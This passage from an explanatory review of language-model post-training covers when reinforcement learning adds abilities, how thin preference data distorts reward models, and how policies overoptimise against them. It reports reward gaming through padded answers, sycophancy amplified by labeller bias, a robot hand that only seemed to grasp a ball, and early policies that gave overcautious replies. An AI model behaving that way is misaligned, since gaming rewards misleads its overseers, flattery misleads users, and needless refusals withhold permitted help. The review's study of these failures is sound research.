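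On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the selection studies. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when pretraining leaves room for improvement and the training problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

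They also varied how much of the pretraining data used a new setting for the problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. Pretraining included only the simplest problems in the new setting, with two operations each, and reinforcement learning then covered problems of every length in both settings. If the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the model didn't learn to solve problems there, but with 1% it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. One percent of 10 billion tokens would be about 100 million, far more than people could write for a seed dataset.

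Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, approach the same disagreement through theory. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and disorder. If an answer's energy is the negative of its score, the optimal policy from the previous section has the same form as that balance. The same framework covers training on demonstrations if answers have low energy when they are more common in the demonstrations than in the base model's output. As long as the model stays close to the base model, reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations both mostly reweight what it could already produce.

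In this account, the effect of reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether a behaviour is in the model's "accessible support", meaning what the model can practically produce with limited sampling and training. Some behaviours are common enough that demonstrations or rewards only need to stabilise them. Others appear once in a few hundred tries, and reinforcement learning can make these common, which looks like a new ability on a benchmark even though the model could already produce them. Some solutions are much rarer because they require several unlikely steps. A solution with five steps, each of which the model gets right 5% of the time, would appear about once in 3 million tries. Rewards for single steps, a search that keeps promising partial solutions, or outside tools can help a model reach such solutions. If the base model has no chance of producing a behaviour, there is nothing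 to reweight, and training has to add new information.

Li and Liu's paper has no experiments, and whether a solution is "accessible", its central term, depends on how many answers the developer samples. A solution that appears once in 1,000 tries is accessible with 10,000 samples but not with 10. The reweighting formula also treats every prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, rewards on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved the model on longer problems that it had almost never solved. Reweighting explains how training made rare successes common on the shorter problems, but not why the improvement spread to the longer ones.

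### When complete solutions never appear

*Primitives and Paths* tests more directly what a model needs before reinforcement learning can work. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required two to four operations in a row, including both F and G, and the model received a reward only if every step was correct.

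Qu fine-tuned three small models on different examples, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@1 on new combined problems before and after the reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs:

| Examples used in fine-tuning | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, plus 100 combined | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
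| F and G separately, plus 300 combined | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |
| Only F separately, plus 300 combined | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |

In the first row, all the models could do F and G almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 tries before reinforcement learning. Neither Qwen model improved afterwards. GRPO rewards an answer for being better than the others in its group, so if all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. Gemma did improve, apparently because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, according to its training logs.

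A hundred worked examples of combined problems changed the result for both Qwen models. With 300, Qwen3 got most of its improvement from supervised fine-tuning, reaching 75% before reinforcement learning began, while Qwen2.5 got most of its improvement from reinforcement learning. The models that had practised only F didn't improve with 100 combined examples but did with 300. Strangely, those models still almost always failed when Qu asked for G alone, although they used G correctly in some complete solutions.

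That last result fits poorly with Qu's broader proposal to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from how often a model produces complete solutions and how well it performs the individual skills. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring the individual skills improves the prediction. They do support the simpler claim that the policy must sometimes produce a complete solution during training. The models are very small and the task is artificial, so the figures of 100 and 300 examples wouldn't apply to a chatbot.

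### What kind of seed helps

DeepSeek's two reasoning models from January 2025 let us examine the same question at a much larger scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without demonstrations. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for following a simple format rule. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that it began to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. The starting accuracy matters because a model that is right on about one try in six already produces plenty of complete solutions to reinforce.

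However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't penalise either fault. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of curated examples of long, readable reasoning, some of them cleaned up by hand. R1 reached 79.8% on the same test and was much easier to read, but it also went through a further large round of supervised fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the initial examples. The comparison does show that initial examples aren't necessary for getting right answers when the base model already finds some of them, and that they are more useful for qualities the reward doesn't measure. Code may be different. Yue and colleagues report that open projects on code and images usually start from fine-tuned models because training straight from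 a base model tends to be unstable and less effective.

Seed data can also teach a model habits of reasoning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With the same reinforcement learning, Qwen improved much more. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked from dead ends, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked nearly as well as correct ones.

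The apparent conflict with Qu's finding that a model needs complete, correct solutions may come from how often the models succeeded at first. Llama solved some puzzles without the examples but stopped improving early, while Qu's Qwen models had no successes. A model that never succeeds needs examples that work through to an answer, while one that succeeds occasionally may benefit more from better ways of searching. People chose the habits shown in the Countdown examples, but a language model wrote the solutions.

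Variety in the seed data can matter more than how well a model performs right after training on it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 2,048 solutions to arithmetic problems that used symbols in place of the usual numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned only to work forwards through the steps, another only backwards, and a third learned from a random mixture. All three solved about 80% of new problems of the same length.

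During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%. The mixed model had learned which approach to use for which kind of problem. The single-strategy models got better at their own method but did not develop the other, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge in any of their runs. Accuracy after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, would have given a developer no reason to prefer the mixed model.

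Training on preferences should, in one respect, depend less on a seed than training with a checker does. A checker gives every wrong answer a zero, so a policy that never succeeds can't improve. A preference model can score one poor answer above another, so the policy can improve before it produces any good answers, provided the model scores poor answers reliably.

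## What goes wrong in a preference model when its data is thin?

When preference data is thin, some of a preference model's scores have little to do with what people want. Data can be thin because people made too few comparisons, but even a large dataset is thin if its prompts cover few kinds of request, it contains few good answers, or only a few people judged it. Collecting more labels of the same sort fixes a shortage of comparisons, but it doesn't help much when the prompts, answers or judges are too similar.

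### How much information the labels carry

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as a yes or no. A strict ranking of K answers has K! possible orders, so it carries at most log₂(K!) bits, which is 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts, which gives at most about 150,000 to 610,000 bits, depending on how many answers they ranked per prompt. Even the higher figure is only 77 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. OpenAI used these rankings to fit a preference model with 6 billion parameters, or about 10,000 parameters per bit at the higher figure.

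A comparison between two answers gives at most one bit of information, and noisy labels reduce that. If labellers pick the better answer 84% of the time, each comparison gives about 0.37 bits.

These figures limit how much the preference model can learn from the labels about what people prefer. But pretraining supplies most of the features, and a few hundred thousand bits could be plenty to determine how to weight them.

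Average accuracy in fact depends surprisingly little on the number of comparisons. For helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, training on 8,000 comparisons instead of 80,000 costs only about 3.5 percentage points. But the test comparisons came from the same source as the training comparisons, so this figure can't show how the model does on anything the data leaves out.

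### Small counts and infinite scores

Suppose labellers compare answers A and B several times, and A wins w times and loses l times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between A's score and B's is log(w / l). The standard error of this estimate, the typical size of its error due to chance, is about √(1/w + 1/l).

| Result | Best-fitting gap | Standard error | Gap with a penalty |
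| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins 4 of 4 | infinite | undefined | 1.04 |
| A wins 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| A wins 300 of 400 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 1.08 |

If A wins every comparison with B, a larger gap between their scores always fits the data better, so no finite gap is best. This happens easily by chance when there are few comparisons. If 75% of people prefer A, four labellers will all pick it 32% of the time. If A wins three out of four, the best gap is finite but very uncertain. Within about two standard errors, the share of people who prefer A could be anywhere from about 24% to 97%. With 300 wins out of 400, the range is about 71% to 79%.

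The last column shows the effect of regularisation, which adds a penalty to discourage extreme values, in this case half the square of the gap. The penalty reduces the infinite gap to 1.04, equivalent to a 74% chance that someone prefers A, and hardly changes the result based on 400 comparisons. It sensibly has the most influence where there is least evidence, but it relies on the assumption that large gaps are unlikely. We still can't tell whether four wins out of four reflect a mild preference or a nearly universal one.

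In real preference data, labellers usually judge each pair of responses only once, so almost every result is one win out of one. The model can still learn from these results because it scores every pair with the same parameters. If the two responses in each of a thousand pairs differ in how plain their language is, all thousand judgments help determine how much plain language should count.

Even so, there may be too few comparisons for the number of parameters. With GPT-3 as the starting model, the simple preference model that trains only a final layer has 12,288 weights to train. If there are fewer comparisons than weights, and no comparison's feature differences are a linear combination of the others', then some choice of weights will predict every label correctly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Statisticians call such data separable. Doubling those weights doubles the gap between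 the two scores in every comparison and lowers the loss, so the scores can grow without limit.

Developers can prevent this by penalising large weights or training only briefly. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained on each comparison only once to limit overfitting. Brief training also keeps the network close to the language model it started from, so where the comparisons provide little evidence, the scores will partly reflect the starting model.

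### When the comparisons don't cover the question

A large dataset can contain very few comparisons that bear on a particular question. Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons of answers about the moon landing. In 9,996 of them, the answers differ only in clarity, and in the other four, they differ only in whether the answer is a list or a paragraph. If people pick the clearer answer and the paragraph at the same rate, three times out of four, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 0.02 for clarity but 1.15 for format, because the comparisons about clarity provide no information about format.

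For a preference model that trains only its final layer, there is a general formula. Let v be the difference between the features of two new answers. The standard error of the gap between their scores is approximately

√(vᵀ H⁻¹ v), where H = Σ p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons in the data. Δ is the difference between the features of the two answers, and p is the probability that people prefer the first one. H grows only in the directions in which the compared answers differed, so the error is small when the data covers the direction of v well and large when it doesn't.

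In 2023, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan proved error bounds for preference models whose scores are weighted sums of features. The bounds depend on which answers the comparisons cover as well as on the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also showed that a policy trained to maximise the fitted scores can do badly. A policy trained on pessimistic scores, which are lower where the data is sparse, can do better if the data covers the kind of answers a good policy would give.

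A preference model trained on too narrow a range of prompts can be unreliable outside that range. Bai and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's early data, preference models trained mainly to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness did "much worse than chance" on the other.

A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would pick the less harmful reply about half the time. One that does much worse must have learned something that consistently favours harmful replies. This is probably because workers with ordinary requests prefer replies that do what they ask, but when someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the reply that helps is the harmful one. A model trained only on harmlessness has the opposite problem, because it learns to favour evasive replies that people with ordinary requests would reject. More comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce either model's mistake.

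Training on a mixture of both kinds of data solved most of the problem. A model trained this way has to distinguish between kinds of request, and larger models did this better. In one experiment, the researchers made the harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much as usual. The error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for their largest, with 52 billion.

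### Few good answers

The harmlessness data also contained almost no good replies to harmful requests after the first turn, so it only "tells models what not to do", as Bai and colleagues put it. This happened because red-teaming workers always continued from the more harmful reply, which made their conversations steadily worse.

A flat refusal such as "I can't answer that" does well by this standard. A better reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the person out of it, which the researchers compare to the work of a hostage negotiator. The preference model's data contained hardly any examples showing that such a reply is better than a refusal. Many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by increasing the number of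 ordinary requests in the reinforcement learning. For future projects, they recommend asking workers to choose the better reply, so that the data includes good ways to handle a harmful request.

The helpfulness data also contained few excellent replies. The final preference model was right on 74% of new comparisons between replies from the original distilled model, 70% between replies that an earlier preference model had picked out as good, and 67% between replies from models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because two excellent replies are harder to tell apart than an excellent one and a poor one. But the researchers also blame the shortage of excellent replies in the training data.

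They tested this by training two preference models on the same number of helpfulness comparisons, about 44,000. One trained only on comparisons of replies from the distilled model. The other's data was split equally among comparisons of those replies, of replies that a preference model had selected, and of replies from models improved by reinforcement learning. The researchers then used each preference model to train a policy, with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model had trained on the mixed data.

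This is good evidence that the quality of the compared answers matters separately from their number. It isn't quite conclusive, because the better answers came later in the project, when the researchers think their crowdworkers had probably improved too.

### Few judges

If a handful of people make all the comparisons, a preference model can't separate their personal tastes from preferences that most people share. For example, if how strongly people prefer a list to a paragraph varies across the population with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average estimated from m judges can't fall below 1/√m, however many comparisons each judge makes. That limit is 0.22 for 20 judges and 0.16 for 40.

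Twenty people is a realistic number, since about that many produced most of Anthropic's data at one stage. The damage may be modest when labellers broadly agree, as OpenAI's test on held-out labellers suggests. But that test couldn't detect a preference that all of OpenAI's labellers shared but the wider public didn't.

### Freedom and love

When the comparisons don't settle a question, the preference model still has to produce a score, and the starting model can determine that score. The most detailed evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who found that Llama models favour words about achievement, while Gemma models favour words about relationships.

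Because a vocabulary is finite, they could score every token in it as an answer instead of choosing examples. To compare values, they used word lists compiled by psychologists, one for "agency", which includes "success" and "skills", and one for "communion", which includes "friends" and "love". They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing ever and half about the worst. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't favouring certain words regardless of the question.

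The difference is moderate. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both gave high scores to communion words such as "love", but Llama models also gave high scores to agency words such as "freedom" and "opportunity".

Christian and colleagues trained some of the models themselves, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and using identical data and settings for both. One dataset was a Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs. The others were samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback.

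The researchers saved the models every 1,000 steps during training on the Skywork data and scored the whole vocabulary each time. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, as expected if it came from the starting models, and then narrowed. The Gemma version's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama version's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision". But the scores settled about a third of the way through training, before the models had trained on every pair once, and the gap never closed.

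The runs with different amounts of data suggest that more comparisons help. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the results were similar for both collections of pairs.

A further experiment shows that 100,000 isn't a general threshold. The researchers trained another set of preference models from Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Even the largest dataset didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of the other two. On the Skywork data, Qwen's gap didn't narrow during training and, if anything, seemed to widen.

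There was also a striking gap between a Llama model and a Gemma model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those researchers used a form of regularisation that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved its values too. Christian and colleagues say that more targeted experiments are needed to find out.

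They also caution that they tracked only two kinds of value during training, and that correcting many at once could take more data. The preference models they trained were small, but the problem may not disappear in larger ones. When they compared the language models themselves, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the difference between the Llama and Gemma families mostly grew with size. The one-word format may be less of a limitation, since earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers a few tokens long.

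The gap may persist because most preference data consists of requests for explanations, code or advice, and very little of it involves a choice between values such as freedom and love. A set of 100,000 pairs could therefore contain only a few relevant ones, and would then behave like the set of 10,000 with only four comparisons of format. If so, a few hundred comparisons about values might narrow the gap more than another 100,000 general ones. Christian and colleagues didn't test this, but they list better-targeted data among the possible remedies.

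### Borrowing preferences from elsewhere

Since new comparisons are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to prepare a preference model before training it on them. Askell and colleagues added an earlier stage of training on online votes and Wikipedia edits, and tested it with seven smaller datasets. These covered summaries, the most plausible ending for a passage, and judgements about ethics.

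With 500 comparisons from the final task, only models with more than about a billion parameters seemed to benefit from preference data from other sources, and they benefited less with 5,000 comparisons. So this additional data helps most when comparisons from the final task are scarce, provided the model is large enough to transfer what it has learned.

How the researchers presented the borrowed data also mattered. They first trained the model to score the answer with more votes above the one with fewer. They then tried a cruder method, which separately labelled the better text in each pair "good" and the worse text "bad". On average, the cruder method was 5 percentage points more accurate than the first after training on 500 comparisons from the final task, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000.

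This result surprised some of the researchers. They think a detailed ranking can conflict with the final task's ranking, so the model has to unlearn it. They tested this with 676 artificial symbols in an arbitrary order. Models that had first learned a scrambled version of the order needed more examples to learn the correct one, and with enough scrambling they did worse than models that had skipped the extra stage. Training on preferences from another source can therefore do harm if they differ too much from the ones a developer wants.

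Training on the borrowed preferences alone usually gave worse results than skipping the stage. The stage helped only when the model was also trained to predict the better answer, token by token. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only to tell good texts from bad ones learns shortcuts, such as relying on length, that don't carry over to other tasks.

POLAR, a method from 2025, uses no votes at this stage. It trains a model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model or from different ones, then fine-tunes it on human preferences. Developers can produce any amount of data for the first step, because they already know which model wrote each text. The method still needs human comparisons to teach the model which text is better, since that can't be learned from knowing which model wrote each one.

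### Stretching a small dataset

Another approach is to generate more training pairs from the ones people have already labelled. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, do this without generating any text. They run each prompt and answer through Llama 3.1 8B and keep the list of numbers it computes at its last layer. They train a small network to compress this list to 16 numbers and reconstruct the original from them. Adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstruction produces a slightly different list, like one from a slightly different answer. They assume that variants of the preferred answer are still better than variants of the rejected one.

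One experiment started with 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The preference model picked the best of 16 new answers to each prompt, and a stronger preference model from Skywork scored its choices. The average score was 1.43 with only the original pairs and 2.20 with eight times as much data. For the best of the methods that generate and label new text, the score went from 1.49 to 1.93, and the method took 13 times as long to run. With just 100 original pairs, expanding the data fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

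The noise has to be realistic. When Tao and colleagues replaced the compression network with samples from a simple bell curve, the score fell to 0.94 as they added more data, well below its starting value.

These are large gains, but people didn't judge the chosen answers, so we don't know how much of the improvement they would notice. The method is closer to regularisation than to collecting data. It trains the preference model to treat answers similar to a good answer as probably good too, which is a reasonable assumption with only 1,000 pairs. It can't show what people think about kinds of request missing from those pairs.

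Another way to stretch a small dataset is to make more use of what the starting model has already learned. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trains a preference model that writes out its reasoning before it names the better answer. For each labelled pair, the method has the model write several judgements without telling it which answer people preferred. It then pairs every judgement that matches the human label with every one that doesn't, so two right and three wrong judgements give six training examples from a single label. Training gives more weight to examples in which the model was confident about both the right judgement and the wrong one.

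They used 3,000 general pairs for the first three tests below and 3,000 pairs of answers to medical questions for the last. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, simply asked to judge | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary preference model | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| GFRIEND | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |

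The 19-point gap over the ordinary preference model on RewardBench is less impressive than it looks, because that model is a weak baseline. It scored below chance on two of the tests, and on all three general tests it did worse than the starting model with no preference training. That suggests something went wrong in fitting it. The first row gives a fairer comparison for the general tests, with gains of between about 6 and 15 points.

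In a separate experiment, the full method was right 83.9% of the time, but leaving out the special weighting reduced this to 66.2%, slightly below an ordinary preference model. A gain of almost 18 points from the weighting alone would be surprising, so the method needs independent testing.

If the gains are real, most of the additional knowledge must come from the starting model, since Zhao and colleagues added no human labels beyond the 3,000. This helps when the starting model understands the subject and the labels only need to show it what to look for. But a preference model that relies more on its starting model may also keep more of that model's values, such as Llama's relative preference for freedom. Tests that measure only accuracy might not detect this.

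## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect preference model?

Training a policy to raise its preference score usually improves its answers at first. If training continues long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

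### Why training finds the errors

A preference model fitted to thin data overrates some answers and underrates others. These errors would largely cancel out over a random set of answers. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the preference model overrates them.

Suppose each answer's score is its real quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will have a score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. The rest is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves, which is that quality rises by a fraction of the rise in score:

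Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Such errors make the score too high, but they don't make the answers worse. The best-scoring of 10,000 answers would still be about 2.7 points better than average, so quality would still be rising. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy moves away from the answers that people compared.

Answer length shows how this can happen. Suppose labellers compare explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, each between 50 and 200 words long. The longer ones usually win because they contain more facts, so the preference model learns to score longer answers higher. Reinforcement learning then makes long answers more probable, and the policy starts to write 300 words, then 600. The preference model continues to raise the score, even though these answers are far too long for a six-year-old. Nobody has compared answers of this length,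 so nothing in the training corrects the mistake. Gao and colleagues report that policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### A large model in place of people

To find out when quality starts to fall, researchers have to evaluate the policy at many points in training, which takes a lot of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" preference model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and fitted smaller "proxy" preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the rest.

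They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model. They used either reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers without changing any parameters, and the new distribution's KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n.

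With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method, and β was smaller for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

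For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The starting policy's average score is 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
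| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the score reaches its maximum of 1.5 at a KL divergence of about 55 and returns to its starting value at about 400.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement. KL divergence, which measures this distance, is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

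One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The curves are smooth because they average over many prompts, but scores on a single prompt can be this erratic. The method is also limited by the gold model's own mistakes, such as scoring the pothole answer above "A sponge" here.

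Training directly on the comparisons with DPO doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse at high KL divergence, often before finishing one pass through the comparisons.

### What more comparisons buy

Proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones to get past the 2,000 threshold, although Gao and colleagues say some of their other findings contradicted this.

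They couldn't find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the size of the peak. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality can't exceed

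σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a policy has no evidence about any others, so the best it can do is pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. Even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the bound by just 37%.

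The formula also suggests that K should be close to log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies increasing the KL divergence by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, based on Alibaba's Qwen3. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold score each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment can't distinguish it from √(log M). The evidence for √(log M) was stronger with the larger proxies and noiseless labels.

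The results of the 2026 experiments changed smoothly from 600 comparisons upwards, so the threshold of 2,000 may be specific to Gao and colleagues' models. However, these experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, without training a policy, and the gold model provided all the labels.

### The split-half test and the square-root relation

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had studied the same problem earlier in 2022 with real human comparisons. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half and fitted a preference model to each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other to check its progress. Both scores should rise if the policy was improving in ways that people like, but only the score from the model it was trained against should rise if the policy was exploiting errors peculiar to that model.

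The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the preference model used in training gave higher scores than the other one. Larger preference models were more robust. When the researchers trained small policies against equally small preference models, the policies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter preference model.

This test probably underestimates overoptimisation. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers and the same kinds of conversation, so the two models could share errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would raise both scores. Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different points in training. The policy improved considerably, but less than the preference model's scores predicted.

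A single policy can also be overoptimised for some requests and undertrained for others. In one early run, the policy's scores on harmful requests were already near the top of the range in the preference data, where there were few comparisons to guide training. Its scores on ordinary requests were still well within that range. Stopping the run earlier would have made the policy less overcautious but also less helpful.

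For much of the training, the preference score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score required about four times the divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small change to the starting policy. That policy hasn't been optimised for the score, so a change of size ε usually alters the score by an amount proportional to ε. KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows in proportion to ε².

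The formula for the optimal policy gives the same relation exactly if the scores of the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a penalty weight of β, the average score rises by σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 · KL).

Bai and colleagues suggest that this relation might help distinguish new skills from existing ones. While the score rises in a straight line with √KL, the policy may just be concentrating on a subset of what it could already do. They call the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and nobody has shown that a departure from the line means a policy has learned something new. The line also describes the preference model's score, which can keep rising after the answers start to get worse.

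### Longer answers

A bias toward long answers is the best-documented error of this kind. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. The review adds that GPT-4 also favours long answers when used as a judge, so the error can look like progress in an automated evaluation. Correcting for length in one such evaluation, AlpacaEval, raised its agreement with a public ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

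Recent models still have this problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning against a preference model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a test of difficult user requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward that took length into account, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the test still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The improvement therefore didn't require longer answers, at least by this test's standards.

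A length correction adds a little information, because it uses the developer's knowledge that extra words have no value in themselves, but it has to be the right correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between score and length even where training was meant to remove the bias, and a further correction raised it to 0.44. The correlation alone doesn't prove an error, since longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects the optimisation towards others.

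### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable.

A slight bias among labellers is enough to cause this. Suppose a user asks for feedback on an argument, and the policy starts out equally likely to agree or disagree. If the two answers are equally good but labellers choose the agreeable one 55% of the time, the preference model will score it 0.2 points higher. With a β of 0.1, the optimal policy will then agree 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how biased comparisons produce a biased preference model, which in turn produces a policy with a much stronger bias. It proposes a change to training that prevents agreement from increasing,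 while keeping the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce.

In this example the preference model predicted the labellers' choices correctly, but the labels were wrong, so Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments wouldn't detect the error. They acknowledge this and cite an earlier example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because that satisfied the people watching.

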